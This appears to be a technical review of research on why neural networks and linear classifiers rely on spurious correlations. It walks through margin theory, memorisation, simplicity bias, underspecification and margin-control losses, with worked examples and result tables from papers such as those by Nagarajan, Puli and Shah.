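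The weight on the spurious variable is 0.09 when $\sigma^2$ is 0.1 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2$ is 10. More data would only make the estimates of these weights more precise.

They also built an image task with this property, Colored MNIST, to test invariant risk minimisation, their alternative to ERM. They labelled each handwritten digit by whether it was below five, but flipped the label at random in 25% of cases, so a rule based on shape can't score more than 75%. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. A network trained with ERM scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A rule that used only colour would have scored 85% and 10%, so the network relied mainly on colour. An otherwise similar network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test set.

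The minority groups in such tasks are not necessarily harder to classify. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a model in which the core and spurious features are normally distributed, with means that depend on the label. The best linear rule for the majority groups gives both features positive weight. The best rule for the minority groups differs only in giving the spurious feature negative weight, and its error rate on those groups is the same as the first rule's on the majority groups. The first rule has higher average accuracy because the majority groups contain more examples.

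### Many weak signals

A photograph can contain thousands of faint regularities, each almost useless by itself. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study how a classifier combines them. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

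When $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

Now suppose an adversary can shift every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06 in this example. This is tiny compared with the natural variation of each feature, but it moves the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average now has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy falls below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues call the weak features non-robust because they predict the label on normal data, but a change too small for people to notice can reverse their correlation with it.

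The conflict affects every classifier in this model. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's normal accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy against this adversary is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on normal data can be right at most 19% of the time against the adversary. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of normal examples. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier must get at least four fifths of these right, so it must usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. But the adversary can reverse the weak features in an example where the strong feature is right, which makes it look just like one where the strong feature is wrong. The classifier will then usually follow the weak features and be wrong.

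The Bayes-optimal predictor is subject to the same bound, so unlimited data would not help. More data might even increase the reliance on spurious features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) considers a learner that weighs accuracy against the complexity of its rule. With few examples, this learner may use only the core features, if they give a simpler rule. Once it has enough examples, the gain in accuracy justifies a more complex rule that also uses the spurious features.

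The proof assumes that no classifier for the task is both robust and highly accurate, but people seem to recognise objects accurately without being fooled by tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. As a check on real data, they trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. Adding more such pixels raised normal accuracy but lowered accuracy against an adversary.

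### When reliance lowers the test loss

In all these examples, the core feature leaves some uncertainty about the label, and the spurious features reduce it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve test performance even when the Bayes-optimal rule would ignore it. In the paper's model, each input has a core part $x$, such as a boat, and a spurious part $s$, such as the blue water behind it. The label $g$ depends only on $x$, plus some random noise. The background predicts the label only because it is correlated with the boat, so it adds nothing once you know exactly how the label depends on $x$. But a trained model has to estimate that relation from a limited number of noisy examples.

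To measure reliance, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core part with an unrelated one, $\tilde{x}$, as if they had put a truck in front of the boat's background. They then calculate the covariance between the model's output for this mixed input and the label of the original picture:

$$\mathcal{C} = \text{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, s),\, g\big).$$

The truck is unrelated to the original label, so any covariance must come from the background. $\mathcal{C}$ is zero for a model that ignores the background.

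Their main results concern linear regression with ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Developers use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise. $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average when there is no penalty and there are more examples than weights, but with a penalty the model generally gives the spurious part some weight.

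For example, suppose that the core and spurious parts are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the label equals the core part. A weight of 1 on the core part and 0 on the spurious part predicts the label perfectly, and the squares of the weights sum to 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, however, weights of about 0.73 and 0.23 give the lowest total loss. Splitting the weight between the two correlated parts reduces the sum of squares to 0.58 and adds only about 0.015 to the expected squared error.

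As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the test loss falls at first, because the model fits less noise, and then rises. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the value of $\lambda$ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still increasing. The proof assumes that there are enough examples relative to the number of features, and that the core features are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. Under these conditions, a developer who chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the test loss will get a model that relies on the spurious feature. A very large $\lambda$ removes this reliance by shrinking all the model's outputs towards zero, which makes the model a poor predictor.

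Setting $\lambda$ to zero may not stop a neural network from relying on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli trained small networks on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks, and the networks still relied on the spurious feature when there was almost no penalty. These networks were over-parameterised, with more parameters than training examples. To explain the result, they analysed a simpler network with a random, fixed first layer, in which training adjusts only the second layer. They proved that with enough parameters this simpler network behaves like linear regression with an added penalty, even when $\lambda$ is zero.

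The size of this hidden penalty depends on the network's activation function, the non-linear step between its layers. With tanh, a common function, the penalty was about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious feature. With a nearly linear function, it was about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappeared. The penalty also implicates the training algorithm, because it arises when gradient descent, the usual training procedure, converges to the smallest weights among the many settings that let an over-parameterised network fit the data perfectly.

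### Models that accuracy cannot tell apart

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) raise a different problem with accuracy in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models with about the same error on held-out data. Like the three rules for telling stars from moons, those models may use different features and behave differently after a distribution shift. Since their test scores are about the same, arbitrary details of training determine which one the developers get.

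One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples comes from genetics, where many variants occur together so often that a model can use one in place of another. They built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each using a different selection of these near-interchangeable variants. All performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as "non-British". A model's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135).

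For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of the ResNet50 network on ImageNet with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on 300 million images. They tested both sets on ordinary images, distorted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

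| Test images | ResNet50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but the accuracy of the ResNet50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones. On average, two ResNet50 copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

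An experiment with language models isolates a particular spurious feature, which these tests don't. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018. They used each copy as the starting point for 20 models, trained with different random seeds to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores of all 100 models correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and compared these gender associations with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

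The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and was only weakly related to performance on the main task. Models therefore did not need to rely strongly on gender to reach high accuracy. In the earlier examples, by contrast, a model had to use the spurious features to reach the highest accuracy. Here the objective is at fault only because it doesn't rule out using them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) similarly argues that a few spurious features may be enough to minimise a loss based on labels alone, whereas a model that must learn to describe the whole input has to learn the core features too.

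Random seeds explain why the models differ, but not what they have in common. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet50 copies by 56 points on average, far more than the copies differed from one another, and even the BERT models with the weakest gender associations had a correlation of about 0.3. If training chose at random among equally accurate models, we would expect some to show no such association.

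### When the core feature is perfect

The Bayes-optimality argument works only if the core feature leaves some uncertainty about the label. If the core feature in the three-feature example were always right, its log-odds would be infinite, and no number of spurious features could outweigh it. In the example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the weight on the spurious variable approaches zero as $\sigma^2$ approaches zero.

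Nagarajan and colleagues make the same point about a classifier with two noisy features, one core and one spurious, both centred on the label. The best rule divides each feature by the variance of its noise and takes the sign of the sum (the paper prints the standard deviation instead of the variance). As the noise in the core feature approaches zero, the spurious feature stops affecting the prediction.

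They argue that this leaves the most puzzling failures unexplained. In Waterbirds, for example, the kind of bird fully determines the label, yet networks trained with ERM still do badly on birds in unusual places. Limited data may be part of the reason, since a network that recognises birds imperfectly can still predict better by using the background. But Nagarajan and colleagues found that networks also relied on spurious features in tasks they had designed to be easy, where a simple rule based on the core feature alone fits every training example.

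## The case that the training algorithm is at fault, even when a perfect feature is available

If an animal's shape fully determines the label, a classifier can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero using shape alone. Trained models still use the background in this case, so a third view blames the training algorithm's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it choose one rule over another that fits the training data equally well.

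Nagarajan and colleagues designed their easy tasks to rule out other explanations. The core feature determines the label and varies in the same way in training and testing. The spurious feature has only two values, like a green or a beige background, and gives no further information about the core feature once the label is known. The model receives the two features as separate inputs, so it doesn't have to disentangle them. In one task, a linear classifier had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and it received one extra number representing the background. At test time, the background always indicated the wrong label, and accuracy was lower the more closely the background had matched the label in training.

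### How gradient descent chooses among perfect classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the classifier is right when $y f(x)$ is positive. This quantity is the example's margin. Written in terms of the margin, the log loss is

$$\ell = \ln\big(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\big).$$

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. It continues even after every example is on the correct side, because the loss never quite reaches zero. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss further. The weights therefore keep growing, and what matters is their direction, or how large they are relative to one another.

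The examples with the smallest margins determine that direction. An example with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and one with a margin of 10 has a loss of 0.00005. As the weights grow, this disparity widens, until nearly all of each step comes from the examples closest to the boundary. In 2018 Soudry and colleagues proved where this leads when a linear rule can separate the classes. The direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which solves

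$$\min_{w,b} \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1 \ \text{ for every example } i.$$

An example's distance from the boundary is its margin divided by the length of $w$. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 therefore also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. This is usually sensible, because it leaves room for new examples to differ a little from the old ones. But any feature, core or spurious, gets weight if it helps to reach the required margins with smaller weights overall.

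That alone does not explain the failure. Suppose the core feature always equals the label and the spurious feature, also $+1$ or $-1$, equals it 90% of the time. With a weight of $a$ on the core feature and $s$ on the spurious one, the margin is $a + s$ for majority examples and $a - s$ for minority examples. Any weight on the spurious feature, positive or negative, reduces the smaller margin, so the maximum-margin classifier ignores that feature, however rare the exceptions are. The failure therefore does not appear in this dataset, even though its four combinations of label and spurious feature seem to reproduce the cow and camel example in full.

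### Fewer exceptions need smaller weights

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the miniature leaves out the differences among real cows. They measured how large a classifier's weights must be to fit digits and small photographs using core features alone, and found that the required weights grew as they added training examples. They do not prove that this always happens. They suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult cases.

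If so, fitting a few exceptions takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole training set. The classifier can use the background to classify the majority and use the shape only as much as the minority requires. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in the size of the required weights a geometric skew.

For example, suppose that the hardest majority examples have a core value of only 0.1 in the direction of their label, while the few minority examples all have a core value of 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 10 to give the hardest examples a margin of 1. If it also uses the spurious feature, weights of about 1.82 on the core feature and 0.82 on the spurious one give every training example a margin of at least 1. The length of the weight vector falls from 10 to about 2, so the maximum-margin classifier uses both features. In new data, it will misclassify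 any example whose background disagrees with its label and whose core value is below 0.45.

Their first theorem puts limits on the spurious weight in any easy task. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the core features that fit the whole training set, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that fit only the minority. If the spurious feature is $+1$ or $-1$, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies, in the informal version of the theorem,

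$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\leq\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\leq\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1.$$

When the ratio of the two lengths is 0.01, the square root is 0.1 and the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.6. An example that had a margin of 1 falls to $-0.6$ or lower, so the classifier gets it wrong. When the two groups are about equally hard to fit, the ratio is close to 1, so the upper limit forces the spurious weight towards zero.

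The lower limit is loose, and the paper says it is not meant to be tight. The proof has the ratio squared under the root, which would give about 0.98 instead of 0.8 when $w_{\text{all}}$ is large.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but a similar argument may explain a failure in a neural network. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, making nearly all of them bluish and about 20 greenish. The tint was unrelated to the label. When every test picture was greenish, the network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points.

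Both the blue and the green colour channels contained each picture, strongly in one and faintly in the other. The sum of the two channels gives the same picture whatever the tint. The difference, blue minus green, gives the picture if the tint is bluish and its negative if the tint is greenish. A rule based on the difference therefore works on almost all the training pictures but fails on the few greenish ones. This makes the difference a spurious feature, though checking whether colour predicts the label would not reveal it. As expected, the failure became smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were greenish.

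### What the first steps of training leave behind

Even where the maximum-margin classifier would ignore the background, a trained model may not, because developers stop training long before it gets there. In the miniature with four groups of points, all the weights start at zero and every example has the same loss. The first step therefore moves each weight in proportion to the feature's average agreement with the label. For the core feature this average is 1. For a spurious feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$, it is

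$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1,$$

which is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9. After one step, the spurious weight is already four fifths of the core weight.

Later steps correct this very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues solve the example exactly for a closely related loss, $e^{-y f(x)}$, and very small steps. After training time $t$ (the number of steps times the step size), the majority margin is $\ln(1 + 2pt)$ and the minority margin is $\ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$. The core weight is half the sum of the two margins and the spurious weight is half their difference. For $p = 0.9$ this gives the following values.

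| Training time | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight divided by core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight levels off at about 1.10 and never falls. Its ratio to the core weight shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing, in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. The steps become smaller as the loss falls, so halving the ratio again would take roughly the square of the training time so far. A second theorem extends this to all easy tasks without a geometric skew. The ratio shrinks at a rate of $1/\ln t$, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. Nagarajan and colleagues call this mechanism a statistical skew.

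In the miniature, the lingering weight does little harm. The core weight is always larger, so reversing the background doesn't change any answers unless the background signal also becomes stronger. At a training time of 1,000, the signal would have to be almost six times as strong to change an answer. The statistical skew is a danger mainly when the new data contain a more vivid background or a less distinct animal.

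Most real datasets have both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical one. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the images in which it agreed until these outnumbered the others by 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin classifier does not change, and any additional reliance on the spurious feature must come from the path that training takes. With both handwritten digits and small colour photographs, networks trained on the duplicated images were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on equal numbers of each.

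The theorems also show that a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on an easy task with neither skew does not rely on the spurious feature. So the data and the algorithm are both at fault, at least in this setting. The skews are properties of the data, but they make the classifier rely on the spurious feature only because the algorithm is biased toward small weights and corrects its early steps so slowly.

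### Memorising the exceptions

In *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue, against Nagarajan and colleagues, that giving the background some weight doesn't mean a classifier will do badly. They show a case in which a classifier gives the spurious feature positive weight and still gets every test example right. They wanted an example in which standard training does worse than guessing even though a perfect core feature is available.

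Each of their examples consists of 300 numbers. One is the core feature, which always equals the label. Another is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large. The remaining 298 are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 such examples, then tested it on data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training examples but stayed below 40% on the test examples. It was right on about 90% of the test examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label, and on about 30% of those in which the feature disagreed. Test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data. By then the training loss was about a billionth, so the low test accuracy was not caused by a failure to fit the training data.

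The training set contained about 100 exceptions, which a rule based on the spurious feature would misclassify. The classifier got them right by using the noise to memorise them. Each example's noise is a string of 298 random numbers that no other example shares, so it can identify that example. If the algorithm adds a small multiple of one example's noise to the weights, that example's margin changes a lot and the other margins hardly change. This is because the dot product of an example's noise with itself is about 298, while its dot product with another example's noise averages zero and typically has a size of about 17.

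Suppose there is only one exception. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the squared length of the weights is 1. The spurious feature is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives the majority a margin of 1 with a squared length of only 0.01, but it leaves the exception with a margin of $-1$. Adding the exception's noise to the weights, multiplied by its label and by $2/298$, raises its margin by 2 and adds $4/298$, or about 0.013, to the squared length. The total is about 0.02, and slightly more once the weights also correct for small changes to the other margins. The maximum-margin classifier minimises squared length, so it favours the spurious feature and a memorised exception over the core feature alone.

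By the same calculation, memorising 100 exceptions would take about 1.3, which is more than using the core feature takes. The calculation shows how memorisation can take less when there are few exceptions, but neither it nor the paper's theorem explains the experiment. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature if there are enough noise dimensions for each exception and the spurious feature is large enough. With the constants in their proof, this requires millions of noise dimensions for each exception and a spurious feature thousands of times as large as the core feature. The experiment shows that standard training can fail badly on an easy task. Some of that failure may be due to slow convergence, as with the statistical skew, and not to the maximum-margin classifier itself.

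Penalising large weights, the usual remedy for memorisation, doesn't help much either. In a version of the task with 800 dimensions, Puli and colleagues found that a tiny penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger ones made it worse than with no penalty at all. A feature that is ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight, so a penalty on weights favours it. Bombari and Mondelli also found that a weight penalty can produce reliance on a spurious feature, though for a different reason.

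### Training for equal margins

In this task, a classifier that uses only a perfect core feature has the same margin on every example. One that relies on the spurious feature has larger margins on the majority than on the exceptions, and the noise makes the margins vary further. The maximum-margin classifier can have such differences because its margins only have to be at least 1. Puli and colleagues therefore propose training for uniform margins.

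They prove that if there are more examples than dimensions, the only linear classifier with the same positive margin on every training example is the one that uses the core feature alone. Each example adds an equation the weights must satisfy. With more equations than weights, random noise has essentially no chance of cancelling the unevenness in the margins that the spurious feature causes.

To bring this about in practice, they use losses that fall as the margin grows, up to a threshold, and then rise again. They call them margin-control losses. Since a bigger margin no longer always means a lower loss, the algorithm can't keep improving its score by making the majority examples ever more certain. It has to bring all the margins close to the threshold, which is difficult with a feature that is wrong for a tenth of the examples. There are four versions:

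- The damped loss multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. With a setting $T$, the ordinary log loss receives $y f(x)\,\big(1-\sigma(y f(x)/T)\big)$ in place of the margin, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. This quantity peaks when the margin is about $1.28T$. (The paper gives $0.278T$, which is the height of the peak.)
- The stitched loss equals the log loss up to a chosen margin $u$. Beyond that point it runs backwards, so that a margin of $u + 1$ is as bad as one of $u - 1$.
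- A third version adds a penalty of $\lambda \ln(1 + f(x)^2)$ to the log loss.
- The last adds $\lambda f(x)^2$. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed this penalty in 2021 on the basis of a different theory.

On the artificial task, classifiers trained with these losses reached perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy within 5,000 to 10,000 passes. Puli and colleagues also tried a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its accuracy was below 40% after 40,000 passes of standard training, and margin control raised it to 100%.

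They then turned to three real datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and its spurious features are mentions of particular demographic groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy. For margin control, it gives the range across the four losses. In the upper half, the researchers knew the groups in the validation set, a separate set of examples for choosing settings and deciding when to stop. In the lower half, they didn't know the groups in that set.

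| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, groups known | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Margin control, groups known | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Standard training, groups unknown | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Margin control, groups unknown | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every margin-control loss did better than standard training on every dataset. But the figures are averages of only two runs, and with known groups, the result for standard training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Margin control also leaves much of the problem unsolved, since even the model trained with the best loss misclassified about a fifth of the worst group in Waterbirds.

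On CelebA, changing the step size and the weight penalty moved the worst-group accuracy of standard training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both make training too unstable for the margins to keep growing, which would have much the same effect as margin control. In support, they show that the best model had a similar loss on the majority and on the exceptions, while a model trained with smaller steps had a higher loss on the exceptions. This fits their theory but doesn't rule out others, because the same settings also limit memorisation in general.

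### Whether the model has to be too large

An earlier explanation was the size of the model. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. They modified plain ERM by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that the four groups counted equally.

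Under this reweighted loss, small models did best on the worst group. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, and the error rose above 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 features had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, and models that fitted the training data perfectly had errors of at least 42.4%. Average error, though, fell as models grew.

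Their explanation is that a small model cannot memorise the exceptions, which now count heavily, so it has to find a rule that works for all groups. A large model can fit every training example, and its inductive bias determines how. If that bias favours memorising as few examples as possible, the model will use the background and memorise the exceptions, because relying on noisy core features would require memorising a larger number of difficult examples from the majority.

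Sagawa and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 3,000 examples, of which 90% belonged to the majority groups. The worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for the largest ones. When they replaced the spurious features with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did better than small ones. The core features were deliberately weak. Even an ideal rule based on them alone would be wrong about 16% of the time, so these simulations do not address the case of a perfect core feature.

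Puli and colleagues present their result as evidence that a model doesn't need to be over-parameterised to fail, since their linear classifier had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples. This conflicts less than it appears to with Sagawa and colleagues' claim about size, which applies once the groups have been reweighted. Puli and colleagues used plain ERM, and Sagawa and colleagues also report that models trained with plain ERM do badly on the worst group whatever their size.

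It may also be better to compare the number of weights with the number of exceptions than with the number of training examples, because a classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions. The experiment had about 100 exceptions and 298 noise dimensions. A model too small to memorise its whole training set can still have ample room to memorise the exceptions. The formal result is weaker support. Puli and colleagues prove that the failure can occur with fewer weights than examples, but the constants in their proof require the exceptions to be rarer than one in a million.

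In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolate the role of memorisation more directly. They trained a classifier on two versions of a task, one with noise and one without. In both, the spurious feature was larger than the core feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time, so the classifier learned it first and got the majority of examples right. Most of the remaining loss then came from the exceptions. Without noise, the classifier had to shift to the core feature to reduce that loss, after which it was right on new examples of both kinds. With noise, it used the noise to memorise the exceptions, which left almost no loss to push it towards the core feature, and it failed on new exceptions.

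Bayat and colleagues also state a theorem for linear classifiers with a very weak weight penalty. As the number of training examples grows, the classifier without noise comes to classify every new example correctly, while the one with noise comes to follow the spurious feature on every new example. The result with noise requires many noise features and, again, a spurious feature that is large compared with the others.

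Both this theorem and the one by Puli and colleagues depend heavily on that assumption. Making the spurious feature ten times as large makes it easier to learn, because gradient descent changes its weight faster and a smaller weight is enough to have the same effect. The background in a photograph is not literally a larger number than an animal's shape, so whether these results apply to photographs depends on whether real networks learn backgrounds more readily than shapes.

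## Why networks prefer features that are easy to learn

Researchers have tested which features networks learn most readily by training them on data in which several features predict the label equally well. The networks still strongly favour some features, even though any of them would give the same accuracy. This is a second reason to think the training algorithm contributes to networks learning meaningless correlations.

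### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Researchers had mostly treated it as an advantage, because it might explain why very large networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that it also makes networks fragile. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only that feature.

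In one artificial dataset, each example has 50 features, and any one of them is enough to classify every example correctly. One feature is simple. Its values are between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative examples, so one threshold separates the classes. The values of each of the other 49 features fall into five ranges that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four thresholds.

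After training, Shah and colleagues scrambled some of the features by giving each example values drawn from other examples. They scored how well the network ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the score to 0.5, but scrambling all 49 complex features left it at 1 and hardly changed the network's confidence in its answers. The result was the same with 249 complex features.

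The networks could learn the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy. A preference for large margins doesn't explain the result either, because a classifier that combined all the features would have had a much larger margin.

Shah and colleagues analyze a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature, one complex feature that needs two thresholds to separate the classes, and random noise. They prove that the weights on the simple feature grow, while those on the complex feature stay close to their random starting values. This happens even if the classes are much closer together in the simple feature than in the complex one.

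They also made an image dataset by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect on their answers. When trained on the photographs alone, one of these networks told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

The preference can also lower accuracy on new examples from the training distribution. In another experiment, the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 94% to 95% on test data. They scored 98% to almost 100% on the training data, so they had probably memorised many of the examples that the simple feature couldn't classify.

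These experiments show how strong the bias can be, but Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the spurious features in ordinary data are simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. It defines the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

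### Colour before shape

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested features that people can name, using pictures of simple objects that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set, each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of these properties was enough to identify the class. To see which property a network had learned, they tested it on objects that combined the properties in new ways.

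The researchers trained a plain feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, which have quite different designs. All three relied mainly on colour. The feedforward network and the transformer were nearly 100% accurate when colour determined the right answer and about 33% accurate when any other property did, which is chance with three classes. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the comparison, the networks relied mainly on size.

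They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, making age, gender and ethnicity equally predictive of the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This matters for fairness because a network may rely on ethnicity even when another feature would predict the label just as well. None of the three features fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so the networks had probably also learned a cue that nobody had labelled.

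Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to the complexity of the properties. They trained ResNets of different sizes to classify the objects by one property at a time and recorded how many parameters a network needed to fit at least 99% of the training labels.

| Property | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

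This matches the order in which the ResNet used the properties. According to Scimeca and colleagues, many more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. As evidence, they took networks that classified by shape, size or orientation, changed their weights at random and retrained them on the original data. With large enough changes, these networks switched to colour, while networks that started with colour kept using it.

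However, the parameter counts come from the same kind of network whose preferences they are supposed to explain, so they are not an independent measure of simplicity. They show that colour is easy for a ResNet, but it may not be easy for every learner.

### Predictivity and availability

When features are equally predictive, a network's preference for one of them must have another cause. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They asked whether a model could prefer a highly available feature even if it was less predictive than another.

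The researchers generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the sign of the spurious feature matched it. To build the input, they multiplied each feature by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and added the results. They made the spurious feature more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. In other experiments, they made the core feature less available by passing it through random non-linear layers.

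Some reliance on the spurious feature was optimal in this task, so they had to subtract it. They tested each model on $n = 900$ evenly spaced combinations of the two features. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, their measure of reliance is equivalent to

$$R = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(s_i)\right| - \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(c_i)\right|.$$

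$R$ is 1 for a model that uses only the spurious feature and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the model's $R$ minus the Bayes-optimal predictor's $R$.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias also grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers to the network. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer with a non-linear activation function introduced a bias.

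This is consistent with the experiment by Puli and colleagues, in which a linear classifier failed because it could use noise to memorise the exceptions. Hermann and colleagues used data in which all 100 input values are combinations of the same two features, so a linear model has no noise to memorise and can offset a larger feature with a smaller weight.

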